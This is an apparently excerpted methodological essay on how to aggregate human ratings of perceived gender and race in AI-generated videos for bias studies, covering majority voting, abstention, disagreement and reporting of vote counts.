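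Three raters are enough when nearly everyone would choose the same label. But if 55% of viewers would see a man, the majority vote of three raters will be "man" only about 57% of the time, barely more than the 55% expected from a single rater.

The theorem also assumes that raters' errors are independent, but raters who never meet can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. One source of dependence is that all raters see the same evidence, which Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider typical of courtrooms. If a bad photograph makes a woman look like a man, increasing the number of raters from three to a thousand will not correct the error. This hardly matters for a generated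 person, because the study measures only appearance.

Stereotypes that raters share are a bigger problem, because adding raters doesn't correct the errors they cause. For example, 100 generated welders might all look like women to viewers unaware of the job. Suppose the welding gear leads every rater to answer "man" in ten of the videos, and each rater independently answers "man" 10% of the time in the other 90. One rater would label about 81 of the welders as women, a majority of three about 87, and a majority of five about 89. Adding more raters could not raise the number above 90.

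Otterbacher cites Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify images of celestial objects, and where the majority answer differed from the accepted one on up to 23% of tasks. Researchers could discover this because galaxies, unlike generated people, have a correct classification.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that one rater's answers to different videos aren't independent either. If two of a video's three raters call every short-haired figure a man, a short-haired figure in that video will be labelled "man", while three other raters may label an almost identical figure "woman". Assigning raters at random stops such habits from consistently affecting one occupation or generator more than another, but it doesn't remove the habits.

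### How voting exaggerates ambiguous cases

Suppose that all the engineers a generator produces are androgynous, and that 60% of viewers would read each one as a man. If researchers count individual answers, about 60% will be "man". If they take the majority of three answers per video, about 65% of the engineers will be labeled men, and with 15 raters per video, about 79% will be. With a very large panel, nearly 100% will be, because "man" wins nearly every vote. Two research groups with equally careful raters could therefore report quite different shares for the same videos only because one hired more raters per video.

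The effect is smaller in a realistic set, where most figures are clear. In a set of 30 engineers, 20 might look like men to everyone and ten like women to 40% of viewers. Women would then make up 13% of the individual answers, 12% of the majority labels from three raters, 7% of those from 15, and none of those from a very large panel.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues object that a majority vote discards up to a third of the answers with three raters and up to nearly half with a large panel, and that the discarded answers are always the less popular ones. In their simulations, voting also tended to inflate biases that the raters already shared. For example, if a stereotype raises the proportion of viewers who see the androgynous engineers as men from 50% to 60%, majority votes among three raters raise the proportion labeled as men from 50% to about 65%.

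The most common perception is the right measure for a claim about particular videos, such as "27 of these 30 show a man", and for choosing pictures for an experiment. The spread of perceptions is better for a claim about an audience, such as how often viewers of these videos will think they have seen a female engineer. Bias in pictures matters largely through its effect on viewers, so the spread is probably the better measure for many studies that report the majority vote.

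Individual answers, however, include every slip, just as a single rater's labels do. At the 2% slip rate that turned a share of 3% women into almost 5%, two of three raters will slip on the same man only about once in 850 videos, so a majority vote keeps the share close to 3%. Researchers can calculate the share both ways from the same answers. A large gap between the two results means that slips or people whose gender is ambiguous are affecting the share, and the videos with split votes will usually show which.

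### Three raters and seven races

Naik and Nushi used a typical design to study images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They kept the first 50 images with people for each prompt and had three Mechanical Turk raters label each one. The raters held a Master's qualification on Mechanical Turk and earned $12 an hour on average, and the researchers excluded people who had done poor work in a pilot. If at least two raters agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the researchers labeled the image "unclear" and left it out of the study.

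Raters also saw 37 labeled example photographs from the FairFace dataset. Those labels came from votes among earlier Mechanical Turk raters, so the new raters learned how other people had perceived the faces.

Three raters who can answer only "male" or "female" always produce a majority. The questionnaire also let them tick "Unclear", or both genders if the image showed men and women, so all three could give different answers. A combined label of "unclear" can therefore mean either that two raters agreed they couldn't tell or that three raters were each confident of a different answer.

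Race splits more often because there are more ways to disagree. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the proportions of viewers who would give each answer, then:

probability of a three-way split = 6 × Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*p*ₖ, added up over every set of three different answers

If 40% of viewers would call a face Latino, 30% Middle Eastern, 20% White and 10% Indian, three raters will all give different answers 30% of the time. For an androgynous face that 50% would call male, 40% female and 10% unclear, they will all differ 12% of the time. The relative gap was larger in the PHASE photographs, where raters all gave different answers on race for 9.9% of people and on gender for 0.4%.

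Leaving out the split images biases the results, because a face that looks White to everyone never splits. Suppose 40 of 50 lawyers look clearly White, and the other ten look like the face described above. "White" then makes up 84% of the individual answers. The majority vote leaves out about three of the ten ambiguous lawyers and labels one "White", so the White share of the remaining images rises to 87%.

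Researchers can avoid some of these splits without collecting new labels. If they plan to report a single Asian category, they should merge the answers before the vote. When three raters answer "East Asian", "Southeast Asian" and "White", no answer has a majority, but merging the first two gives "Asian" two votes out of three. If raters may tick several races, voting on each box separately also helps. When one rater ticks "White", another ticks "White" and "Latino", and a third ticks "Latino", no two complete answers match, but each box has two votes out of three. Naik and Nushi let raters tick several races but do not report whether they counted votes by box or by complete answer.

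### Asking more raters about split items

In *FairFace*, when three raters gave three different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) sent the photograph to three new raters and discarded it only if the new group didn't agree either. If two matching answers were enough in the second round too, the ambiguous face from the earlier example would be discarded 9% of the time instead of 30%.

If a second round of raters is added, it is better to pool the answers from both rounds than to count only the second. Suppose the first three raters answer "White", "Latino" and "Middle Eastern", and the next three answer "Indian", "Indian" and "White". Counting only the second round would label the person Indian, although "White" and "Indian" each received two of the six votes. It is also better to decide beforehand how large a lead a label needs.

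Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the photographs where its predictions differed from them. This finds mistakes with little work, but it can also bias the labels towards the model's predictions, because nobody rechecks a wrong label that matches the prediction.

When there are two possible answers, researchers can also save money by starting with two raters and asking a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same label as asking all three. If each rater gives the usual answer 90% of the time, the first two will disagree on 18% of videos, so the average video needs 2.18 answers instead of three. But when the first two agree, researchers don't learn whether a third would have disagreed.

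### How many votes a label needs

Some researchers accept only unanimous answers. Otterbacher needed 12 photographs for her experiment on how people describe others, and kept trying new ones until five students all agreed on the race and gender of the person in each. This is a sensible way to choose experimental material, since an ambiguous photograph would have made her comparison less clear.

Keeping only unanimous answers is a bad way to measure a group's share, because a generator may draw one group less clearly than another. Suppose 20 of 30 figures are men whom 98% of raters recognise as men, and ten are women whom 80% recognise as women. A majority vote among three raters puts the share of women at 30%, fairly close to the 33% in the set. If researchers keep only unanimous answers, they lose about half of the women but only 6% of the men, and the share of women falls to 21%.

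In *Imagining an Engineer*, Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018) trained a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, on 13,634 photographs of engineering researchers. Fifteen people then rated each of 60 of the photographs and 60 generated faces. A label needed at least eight votes, and the study recorded enough votes to show the effect of this threshold.

| Label | Photographs | Generated faces |
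|---|---|---|
| Mostly masculine features | 83.3% | 94.9% |
| Mostly feminine features | 16.7% | 5.1% |
| White skin | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Non-white skin | 30.9% | 13.6% |

The generator seems to have amplified the imbalance in its training data. The percentages for skin colour correspond to 55 photographs and 59 generated faces rather than 60 of each, so Jain and colleagues apparently dropped images on which no answer reached eight votes. Even if all five missing photographs had shown White people and the missing generated face had been non-white, the non-white share would still have fallen from 28% to 15%.

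Jain and colleagues also counted the labels at every threshold from one vote to 15. Every image received at least one vote for mostly masculine features, so at a threshold of one, all the photographs and generated faces are labeled masculine. No image received 13 votes for feminine features, so at a threshold of 13, neither set contains a face labeled feminine. Jain and colleagues write that the results would have been the same at any threshold, but at these two extremes the gender difference between the sets disappears.

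None of the photographs reached 13 votes, which is odd because they showed real people and ten had a majority for "feminine". The images were only 64 pixels wide, which may have hidden a lot of detail. A few raters who answered "masculine" to everything would also explain both extremes. Such raters have a veto when the threshold is near either end, but two or three of them have little effect when it is eight.

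*Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 25 to 30 raters per image, compared two generators of this type. The share of feminine faces fell as the threshold rose for DCGAN, the kind used in the first study, but not for the newer ProGAN. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that DCGAN generated women less well. A strict threshold would therefore have made DCGAN look more biased relative to ProGAN, partly because its women were harder to recognise. Generating women badly is also a fault, but it should be measured separately.

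### Discussion, averages and weights

Raters can also talk until they agree. *New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image generators changed a person's gender, age or skin tone when editing a photograph, for example to show the person as a lawyer. Five people judged pairs of original and edited images on their own, then discussed their disagreements until they had one answer for each pair.

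Discussion helps when some raters have missed a detail. If one rater noticed a face reflected in a window during the last second of a clip, the others can look again. When raters disagree about an androgynous face, there is no missed detail to find, and the most confident rater may persuade the others. A three-to-two vote then becomes five to nothing, which hides the disagreement. Researchers who use discussion should save each rater's answer beforehand and calculate agreement from those answers.

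For attributes with a natural order, averaging is often better than voting. Fraser and colleagues turned their labels into numbers, with +1 for darker skin and 0 for in-between. If two raters answered "darker" and one "in-between", the image received 0.67. A majority vote would have labelled it "darker", the same as an image that all three raters had labelled "darker".

Averaging also loses information. If men and women are at opposite ends of a gender scale with 0 at its midpoint, an average score of 0 for a set of images could come from 50 men and 50 women or from 100 androgynous people. Racial categories have no order, so labels such as "Black" and "East Asian" cannot be meaningfully averaged.

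Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose asking raters to compare items instead of labeling them. For skin tone, raters would see two people and say whose skin is darker, so it wouldn't matter where each rater draws the line between "lighter" and "darker". The Elo system, used to rank chess players, turns the answers into scores by moving points from the loser of each comparison to the winner. In the simulations, this usually classified items more accurately than majority votes did. But because points only move between items, the average score never changes. A generator that draws only light-skinned people and one that draws only dark-skinned people would have the same average score, unless raters compared the two sets with each other or with reference pictures.

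Another option is to give reliable raters more weight. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with provisional labels and uses them to estimate how often each rater confuses each category with another. It then recalculates the labels using these error rates and each category's frequency, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing.

Two raters who are each right 60% of the time might answer "man" while a third, who is right 95% of the time, answers "woman". If men and women are equally common in the set, the probability that the figure is a woman is 89%, so the third rater's answer outweighs the other two. If 90% of the figures are men, the same three answers make "man" slightly more likely.

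This method is statistically sound but awkward in a study of bias. It uses the fact that the generator produces more men as evidence that an individual figure is a man, much like a rater who assumes that a surgeon must be a man. It also measures raters' reliability by their agreement with each other, so it will count someone as unreliable for seeing androgynous figures differently from most people.

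Majority voting is less reliable when one group is rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) studies how much rater error is tolerable, for a given mix of categories, before majority voting stops being the best way to recover the true labels. With three equally accurate raters, a two-to-one vote for "woman" is more likely right than wrong only if the raters' error rate is lower than the share of women in the set. If 3% of the figures are women and raters err 5% of the time, 63% of such votes will be wrong. It makes sense to send all two-to-one votes to more raters, because rechecking only the votes for "woman" would catch men wrongly counted as women but miss women wrongly counted as men.

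Methods more complex than a majority vote are seldom worthwhile with careful raters. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the answers of 11 language models by simple majority, because earlier studies had found that this beat Dawid and Skene's method with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. If a few raters are clearly careless, excluding them is easier to explain than weighting their answers.

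### Keeping every vote

The strongest criticism of majority voting is that it silences minority perspectives. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that treating disagreement as noise has this effect, and that the result tends to reflect a Western, White and male view. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority label in eight labelling tasks and found that, in most cases, the majority label under-represented or ignored the perspectives of a substantial number of raters.

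Much of this criticism comes from work on subjective judgements, such as whether a text is offensive, where people's values differ. It probably matters less for perceived gender, since most figures' gender is clear and Zhao and colleagues found no sign that men and women label gender differently. It could matter a lot for perceived race when a figure's race is ambiguous.

Suppose 80% of the raters come from a country where 30% of people would call a certain face Latino, and 20% come from a country where 90% would. Overall, 42% of the raters would call the face Latino, but a majority vote among three raters would label it Latino only 38% of the time, and a vote among a very large panel almost never would. If the researchers have kept the individual answers, they can still see how the second group perceived the face. They can also calculate that 60% of an audience drawn equally from both countries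 would call it Latino.

Recruiting a more varied pool of raters doesn't solve this by itself. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that even an evenly sampled pool misrepresents the wider population if researchers then combine the answers into one label. Three votes also reveal little about a single figure. If 60% of viewers see a man, three raters will still all agree 28% of the time. The spread of votes becomes informative when researchers add it up over many videos.

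Individual answers are also more useful for training a classifier. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows mathematically that a model fitted to every answer can be calibrated, meaning that when it gives "man" a probability of 60%, about 60% of raters would answer "man". A model fitted to majority votes instead estimates how likely "man" is to win the vote, so it is overconfident about ambiguous faces.

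Publishing the votes takes very little space. For 30 engineers, a short table is enough:

| Votes for "man" and "woman" | Videos |
|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 22 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 |

By majority vote, four of the 30 engineers are labeled as women, or 13%. Of the 90 individual answers, 13 label the engineer as a woman, or 14%. Among the 23 videos on which all raters agreed, the share is 4%. Readers who disagree with the researchers' choice of rule can apply another because the researchers published more than the 13% figure.

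## What "other" and "can't answer" do to the results

All 90 answers about the engineers were "man" or "woman", but in practice some answers assign a figure to neither group. Researchers often label these "unclear" and exclude them. They may include a mail truck without a driver, a welder behind a mask, an androgynous lawyer, and a lawyer who looks Middle Eastern in a study that doesn't offer that label. Excluding the truck does no harm, but excluding the people can shift the measured share by several percentage points, in a direction that depends on who they are.

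### Five reasons for a missing label

| What happened | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No person visible | An empty mail truck | The generator did not show the subject of the prompt. |
| No cues visible | A pilot in silhouette | Viewers see a person but nothing that suggests a gender. |
| Ambiguous appearance | A well-lit face with long hair and a beard | Viewers see cues, but the cues conflict. |
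| Category not on the list | A lawyer who looks Middle Eastern, with only "White" and "Black" on offer | The rater has a definite answer and nowhere to put it. |
| Raters disagree | "White", "Latino" and "Indian" for one face | Each rater may be certain. Only the combined label is missing. |

Some datasets use one label for both scenes without people and scenes where people are mostly hidden. *It is not Sexually Suggestive, It is Educative* (2023), which presents a set of labelled TikTok videos, uses "None" both for videos without people and for videos with only limited cues, such as hands. If 20 of 100 generated welding videos had that label, they could all show empty workshops, which are irrelevant to gender, or they could all show gloved hands, which many viewers would assume were a man's. The dataset has a separate label, "Nonconforming", for people whose appearance departs from traditional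 norms. Without it, readers couldn't tell from the labels whether any videos included androgynous people.

The label "unknown" can also come from a rule instead of a rater. According to *Data Cards*, 39.5% of people in the MIAP photographs have an unknown perceived gender, and raters were instructed to choose that answer when they were unsure. But *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports that the dataset's creators automatically set the gender of everyone labelled "Young" to "unknown". A child whom every rater would have called a girl therefore gets the same label as a person whose gender raters couldn't tell, so the 39.5% doesn't measure how often raters were unsure.

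Merging "other" with "can't answer" distorts race results the most. Suppose raters label 18 of 30 generated lawyers "White", six "Other" and six "Can't answer". The six "Other" lawyers appear to belong to a group that isn't on the list, so they should stay in the total. Leaving out only the "Can't answer" lawyers makes the White share 18 out of 24, or 75%. If the researchers discard both answers as "unclear", the share becomes 100%. Sun and colleagues offered their Sora raters both answers, so the two can be counted separately.

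How often raters choose "Other" depends mostly on which other options the list offers. The published counts for the PHASE photographs cover seven racial groups and "unsure", which raters chose 5,578 times (5.3%). The remaining 220 of 105,801 answers (0.2%) were presumably "Other". If the list had offered only "White" and "Black", about 24% of the answers would have gone under "Other", assuming that raters didn't choose one of the two groups anyway.

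Disagreement also needs its own label, as Garcia and colleagues gave it. For race, about 4,500 of the 35,347 people in PHASE (13%) had no majority label, while a majority chose "unsure" for 1,289 (3.6%). In about three quarters of these cases combined, at least two of the three raters named different races, so reporting them all as 16% "unclear" would misleadingly suggest that raters often could not see a person's race.

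Sometimes a questionnaire combines "other" and "can't answer" into one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) uses online comments that people had rated "Very Toxic", "Toxic" or "No/Unsure". Its analysis has to assume that some unknown fraction of those who chose "No/Unsure" would also have accepted "Toxic", because the combined option doesn't show how many would have. A questionnaire about race that offers "None of these/unsure" would create the same problem.

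### How often raters abstain

Generated portraits seldom leave raters without any cues. Fraser and colleagues report the share of images for which at least one of their three raters saw none:

| Generator | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| DALL-E 2 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion | 6% | 1% | 11% |

With 408 images per generator, 6% is about 24 images. In some, the person faced away from the camera or had an object in front of their face. Others were blurred or showed skin in unrealistic colours such as purple. The prompts asked for a portrait and the researchers kept only colour images in a photographic style, so scenes of people at work would probably produce higher rates.

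Fraser and colleagues removed these images before analysing the rest. Removing 6% of the images can't change the results much, but an image without cues is also a result. They discuss the idea, from earlier work by Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, that a generator could respond to an ambiguous prompt with an equally ambiguous picture. If a generator showed 28 of 30 doctors from behind, in shapeless coats, and the other two looked like men, it would hardly be promoting a stereotype about doctors' gender. But researchers who dropped the 28 ambiguous images would report that 100% of the doctors were men.

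Raters abstained far more often on the COCO photographs. Zhao and colleagues selected people whose bounding boxes covered at least 5,500 pixels, or about 74 by 74, because they expected raters could judge gender and skin colour at that size. The instructions told raters to mark "Unsure" if the person was too small or unclear. After combining three answers per person, the researchers labelled 47.4% of the 28,315 people male, 23.7% female and 26.6% "unsure". Another 2.2% had no consensus.

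PHASE used nearly the same minimum size, 5,000 pixels, and also offered "unsure", yet the vote on gender came out as "unsure" for only 0.8% of people. Differences between the photographs probably explain much of the gap. Garcia and colleagues also checked every box by hand and discarded those that contained several people or none. The wording may have contributed too, since the COCO instructions practically invited raters to abstain on small figures. Researchers therefore can't assume that an abstention rate from one study will hold in another, even for the same attribute.

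The studies also calculated their rates differently. Fraser and colleagues counted an image if any rater saw no cues, while the COCO and PHASE figures come from a vote. If 6% of images have at least one "no cues" answer, such answers make up between 2% and 6% of all individual answers. In PHASE, 1.9% of individual answers about gender were "unsure", more than twice the share after voting.

### What the unresolved people could change

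The simplest way to report the COCO result is to drop everyone without a gender label:

male share = 47.4 ÷ (47.4 + 23.7) = 66.7%

This assumes that two thirds of the unresolved people are male as well. Without that assumption, the data only show that the male share is between 47.4%, if all the unresolved people were female, and 76.3% (100 − 23.7), if all of them were male. The gap of 28.9 percentage points is the share of people who are unresolved.

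Bounds separate firm conclusions from weak ones. Men outnumber women in COCO unless fewer than about 9% of the unresolved people are men, which is hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues also report 2.0 times as many males as females, but this ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.2. Researchers who can defend a narrower assumption about the unresolved people get a narrower range. For example, if between half and four fifths of them are men, the male share is between 62% and 71%.

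When some people are left unlabelled, a small group's possible share can range widely relative to its size. Zhao and colleagues labelled 61.0% of the people in COCO lighter-skinned and 8.1% darker-skinned, which left 30.9% with neither label. Darker-skinned people make up 11.7% of those with a label, but their share of all the people in COCO could be from 8.1% to 39.0%.

For photographs, the true share lies within the bounds as long as the labels are correct, because each unresolved person has a gender that the raters couldn't see. A generated silhouette has no hidden gender, so the bounds for a set of generated people show only how far the result could move if raters assigned every figure to one of the two groups. They are still worth reporting because another team might have used a questionnaire without an "unsure" option. They don't replace a confidence interval, which covers the separate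 uncertainty from having only 30 or 100 videos.

### Abstention is not random

Dropping unresolved people skews the results if it removes different proportions of men and women. In COCO, raters contradicted each other most often on children, people with obscured faces, and people whose features defy gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Losing this last group is a problem for a study of stereotypes. When a generator departs from the stereotype by drawing short-haired women in overalls, those are the women most likely to be dropped.

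Suppose that a generator produces 100 mechanics, and that viewers with a clear view of each would call 60 of them men and 40 women. In the actual images, the raters fail to resolve 5% of the men and 25% of the women:

| | In the set | Unresolved | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Women | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 87 |

The measured share of men is 57 out of 87, or 65.5%, even though no rater gave a wrong answer. The original 60% falls between the bounds of 57% and 70%.

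The overall abstention rate of 13% doesn't reveal the direction of the error. If all 13 unresolved mechanics had been men, the measured share would have been 54%, and if all had been women, 69%. What matters is the difference between the groups. If *a* is the proportion of men who go unresolved and *b* the proportion of women, then dropping them changes the ratio of men to women as follows:

measured ratio = original ratio × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

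Here the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or 1.9.

A gap of this size has occurred with generated people, though the rater was an AI model. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images from prompts that asked for "a man" or "a woman" in one of 20 occupations, and had two AI models, Gemini and Claude, judge the perceived gender. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Claude never chose the opposite of the requested gender, but it called 13% of the requested women unclear and only 1% of the men. Dropping the unclear images from a set with equal numbers of both would lower the share of women from 50% to 46.8%.

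The researchers also tested a method that makes the generator pose men and women more alike, for instance by showing both at work instead of having the woman smile at the camera. With this method, Claude labelled 21% of the women and 0.5% of the men unclear, so the same calculation gives 44.3% women. Someone looking only at the resolved images would conclude that the method reduced the number of women, when it had only made some of them look less conventionally feminine. Gemini recognised the requested gender in nearly all of these images, with or without the method, so whether a person goes unresolved depends on the labeller as well as the picture.

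Different kinds of missing label can also be skewed in opposite directions. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) examined the captions that people had written for COCO photographs. When writers contradicted each other about someone's gender, the person was more often a woman whom some had taken for a man, perhaps because men are so common in the collection that writers expected one. But writers used neutral words such as "person" more often for men. Dropping the contradictions would remove too many women, and dropping the neutral captions would remove too many men. (A neutral word in a caption is weaker evidence than "unsure", since nobody had asked the writers about gender.)

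Majority voting removes some race labels more often than others. In PHASE, "Middle Eastern" made up 5.2% of individual answers but only 1.1% of majority labels, because the raters who chose it were either outvoted or part of a three-way split. "White" rose from 59.8% to 62.5%. A study that reported only majority labels would therefore put the share of Middle Eastern people at about a fifth of what the individual answers suggest.

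People can also be left out of the labels without an abstention being recorded. The older labels for the MIAP photographs left some men in suits without boxes. Schumann and colleagues point out that raters who drew boxes only for men, women, boys and girls could have missed a person of unidentifiable gender in the same way. Screening videos by asking raters whether each one shows "a man or a woman" would have the same effect.

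Researchers can check whether abstention is selective by generating some extra videos from prompts that name a gender, as Chakraborty and colleagues did. If raters can't resolve 25% of "female mechanics" and 5% of "male mechanics", dropping the unresolved figures from the main set probably understates the share of women. In the earlier example, dividing each count by its resolved proportion would recover the correct totals of 60 men (57 ÷ 0.95) and 40 women (30 ÷ 0.75). In practice, the correction is only rough, because a generator may make women look more feminine when the prompt asks for a woman, and some figures will not match the gender in the prompt.

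### How to count incomplete votes

With three raters, most problems arise when one answers "male" and two abstain, or when one answers "male", one answers "female" and one abstains. Researchers need to choose a rule for these cases before they see the results.

| Rule | "Male", "can't answer", "can't answer" | "Male", "female", "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|
| An abstention counts as a vote, and two of three votes must match | Can't answer | No consensus |
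| Only named genders count, and the one with more votes wins | Male | No consensus (tie) |
| Only named genders count, and two must match | No label | No label |
| A single abstention removes the item | Removed | Removed |

Counting only the answers that name a gender, and using the most common one as the label, keeps the most data but can let a single rater decide. Suppose 40% of viewers would call a masked surgeon male, 10% would say female, and 50% couldn't tell. Under this rule, three raters would produce the label "male" 65% of the time, and nearly half of those labels would come from a single answer. If abstentions count as votes, "male" wins only 35% of the time. When only one rater answers, that rater may well be the one who assumes that surgeons are men.

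Fraser and colleagues removed an item after a single abstention, which errs in the other direction. This rule discards "male, male, can't answer", so one cautious rater can remove many fairly clear figures. For the masked surgeon, only one set of votes in eight would be kept.

Counting an abstention as a vote is the best default. Requiring two matching genders excludes the same items from the share, but it leaves their labels blank, so readers can't tell whether the raters saw too little to judge or disagreed. Zhao and colleagues treated a person as "no consensus" if there was no majority or if the gender labels contradicted each other. Read literally, that rule also covers "male, male, female", which an ordinary majority vote would label "male". A study that calls its method "majority vote" may be using any of these rules.

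The two patterns also call for different follow-up. When two of three raters can't see any cues, most additional raters will abstain too, so the money is better spent on more videos. Answers of "male," "female" and "can't answer" suggest that the person's appearance is ambiguous, and five or ten more answers would show whether viewers lean one way.

### Forced choice or abstention

The best argument for forced choice is that it captures the impression an ordinary viewer would form. Someone who scrolls past an androgynous doctor may well take the figure for a man or a woman without noticing any doubt. If 60% of raters lean towards "man", the individual answers will show it, whereas an "unsure" option might attract most of those raters and hide the leaning.

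*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which applies findings from survey research to data labelling, explains that survey respondents often "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an acceptable answer instead of weighing all the options. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) reports that the psychologist Jon Krosnick counted choosing "I don't know" as one form of satisficing. A hurried rater may therefore choose "can't answer" for figures they would have labelled after a second look.

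If "can't answer" is removed, a hurried rater can still answer at random or always choose the same answer, which Krosnick also counts as satisficing. Both are harder to detect than abstaining. A "woman" label chosen at random looks like any other, whereas researchers can find hurried abstainers by comparing each rater's abstention rate with that of other raters on the same videos.

Forced choice is hardest to defend when no cues are visible, because the answer then reflects only the rater's beliefs about the job. People readily give such answers. An earlier team had taken gender labels for 5,413 COCO images from the captions. Zhao and colleagues contradicted only 1.4% of these labels, but judged that another 32.3% of the images couldn't be reliably labelled with one gender, for example because the person was too small or the image showed people of different genders.

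Crowdsourcing researchers have studied how pay affects whether workers skip questions. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, note that workers who earn a fixed amount per task attempt questions even when they are unsure. They propose letting workers skip and basing part of the pay on the product of their scores on hidden test questions. A correct answer multiplies that part by 1 ÷ *T*, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With *T* at 0.75, a worker who is 60% sure expects a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8 from answering and 1 from skipping, so skipping earns more on average. Answering earns more on average only when the worker is more than 75% sure.

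In nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 35 workers for each version of each task, workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. Skipping leaves fewer answers to combine, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes among three to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. The version with skipping still had fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer. But the versions differed in both pay and answer options, so the results don't show how much the option to skip helps on its own.

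The pay scheme would be a bad choice for labeling perceived gender or race. Shah and Zhou designed it for questions with one correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. If raters could lose their bonus for seeing a generated face differently from the researchers, they would start to predict the researchers' answers and skip ambiguous faces, where their own perception is most informative.

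Without such a scheme, researchers have to pay for abstentions. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, warn that workers who earn nothing for "unsure" would rather guess, but that paying for it spends the budget on answers that provide no labels. They calculate when paying for "unsure" is worthwhile. If *μ* is the average probability that a worker is right, the number of workers needed for a reliable majority grows roughly with 1 ÷ (2*μ* − 1)². If only workers whose probability of being right is at least *T* answer, and they are a proportion *η* of the pool, it grows with 1 ÷ ((2*T* − 1)²*η*).

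Suppose the average worker is right 60% of the time, but 30% of workers are right at least 80% of the time. The first expression is 25 and the second is about 9, so an "unsure" option could save a lot of money if the less accurate workers know when to use it. If the average worker is right 90% of the time and half are right at least 95% of the time, the values are 1.6 and 2.5, and the option costs more than it saves. For gender, most generated faces resemble the second case, so saving money is a poor reason to let raters abstain. A better reason is that "can't answer" sometimes correctly describes what a viewer perceives.

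Raters should be able to abstain and should earn the same whichever answer they choose. Researchers who also want to know which way raters lean can ask everyone who saw the person clearly but couldn't decide, "If you had to choose, would you say a man or a woman?" They should save this answer separately and leave it out of the main result. Asking this about silhouettes makes little sense unless the aim is to study the raters' stereotypes.

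If "can't answer" always leads to a follow-up question, as it does in the model questionnaire, raters who notice may stop choosing it. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites findings that respondents will give incorrect answers if that makes a survey shorter. Asking raters who choose another answer an equally short question, such as how clearly they could see the person, removes this incentive.

### What to report

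Besides the wording of its questions, a study should publish the rule for incomplete votes and the number of videos with each result for each occupation. A total for the whole study isn't enough, because masked welders and clearly visible librarians would average out to a harmless-looking rate. For 100 videos of welders, the report could look like this:

| Result for gender | Videos |
|---|---|
| No person visible | 4 |
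| Man | 60 |
| Woman | 19 |
| Mixed or neutral appearance | 3 |
| Can't answer, no cues visible | 12 |
| No consensus | 2 |

Excluding the four videos without a person leaves 96. The three people labeled as having a mixed appearance stay in the total, so women make up 19 of the 82 resolved figures, or 23%. The other 14 figures are unresolved. If none of them counted as women, the share would be 19 out of 96, or 20%, and if all of them did, it would be 33 out of 96, or 34%. Both shares are below 50%, so women are under-represented relative to that reference share however the unresolved figures are counted. A reference share of 30% would fall inside the range, and the researchers should then report that they can't tell from the labels whether women are under-represented, or generate clearer videos.

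Researchers should also publish how often each rater abstained. If one of three raters accounts for most of the abstentions, the people in the images may be less ambiguous than the table suggests. Researchers should report replaced images too, because replacing an image biases the result in the same way as dropping it, but the sample still looks complete. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) generated 15,000 images of hospital staff and labelled each one male or female. The authors replaced images that showed no person or both a man and a woman, and reported doing so 68 times, which is under 0.5% and hardly matters. Where a surgical mask or head covering partly hid the cues, they decided the gender by majority vote. Those labels look like all the others unless a study marks them, and in a hospital they are probably not spread evenly across the professions.

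## Turning labels into a rate of bias

Researchers can publish every vote and still mislead readers with the headline figure, because the same votes support several different shares. Suppose three raters watch 100 videos of software developers, all from one prompt, and answer "male" (M), "female" (F) or "can't answer" (C):

| Votes | Videos | Label by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| MMM | 50 | Male |
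| MMF | 6 | Male |
| MMC | 8 | Male |
| MCC | 10 | Can't answer |
| MFC | 6 | No consensus |
| FFM | 2 | Female |
| FFC | 3 | Female |
| FCC | 5 | Can't answer |
| FFF | 10 | Female |

The majority vote gives 64 men, 15 women and 21 unresolved figures. From here, the researchers could report any of five male shares:

| Rule | Calculation | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, unresolved videos dropped | 64 ÷ 79 | 81.0% |
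| Majority vote, unresolved videos kept in the total | 64 ÷ 100 | 64.0% |
| Abstentions ignored in the vote | 74 ÷ 94 | 78.7% |
| Unanimous videos only | 50 ÷ 60 | 83.3% |
| Individual votes | 196 ÷ 253 | 77.5% |

Keeping the unresolved videos in the total gives by far the lowest figure for men, 64%. This is correct as a share of all videos, but readers will probably subtract it from 100 and conclude that 36% of the developers were women. Only 15% were labeled as women, and the other 21% had no gender label.

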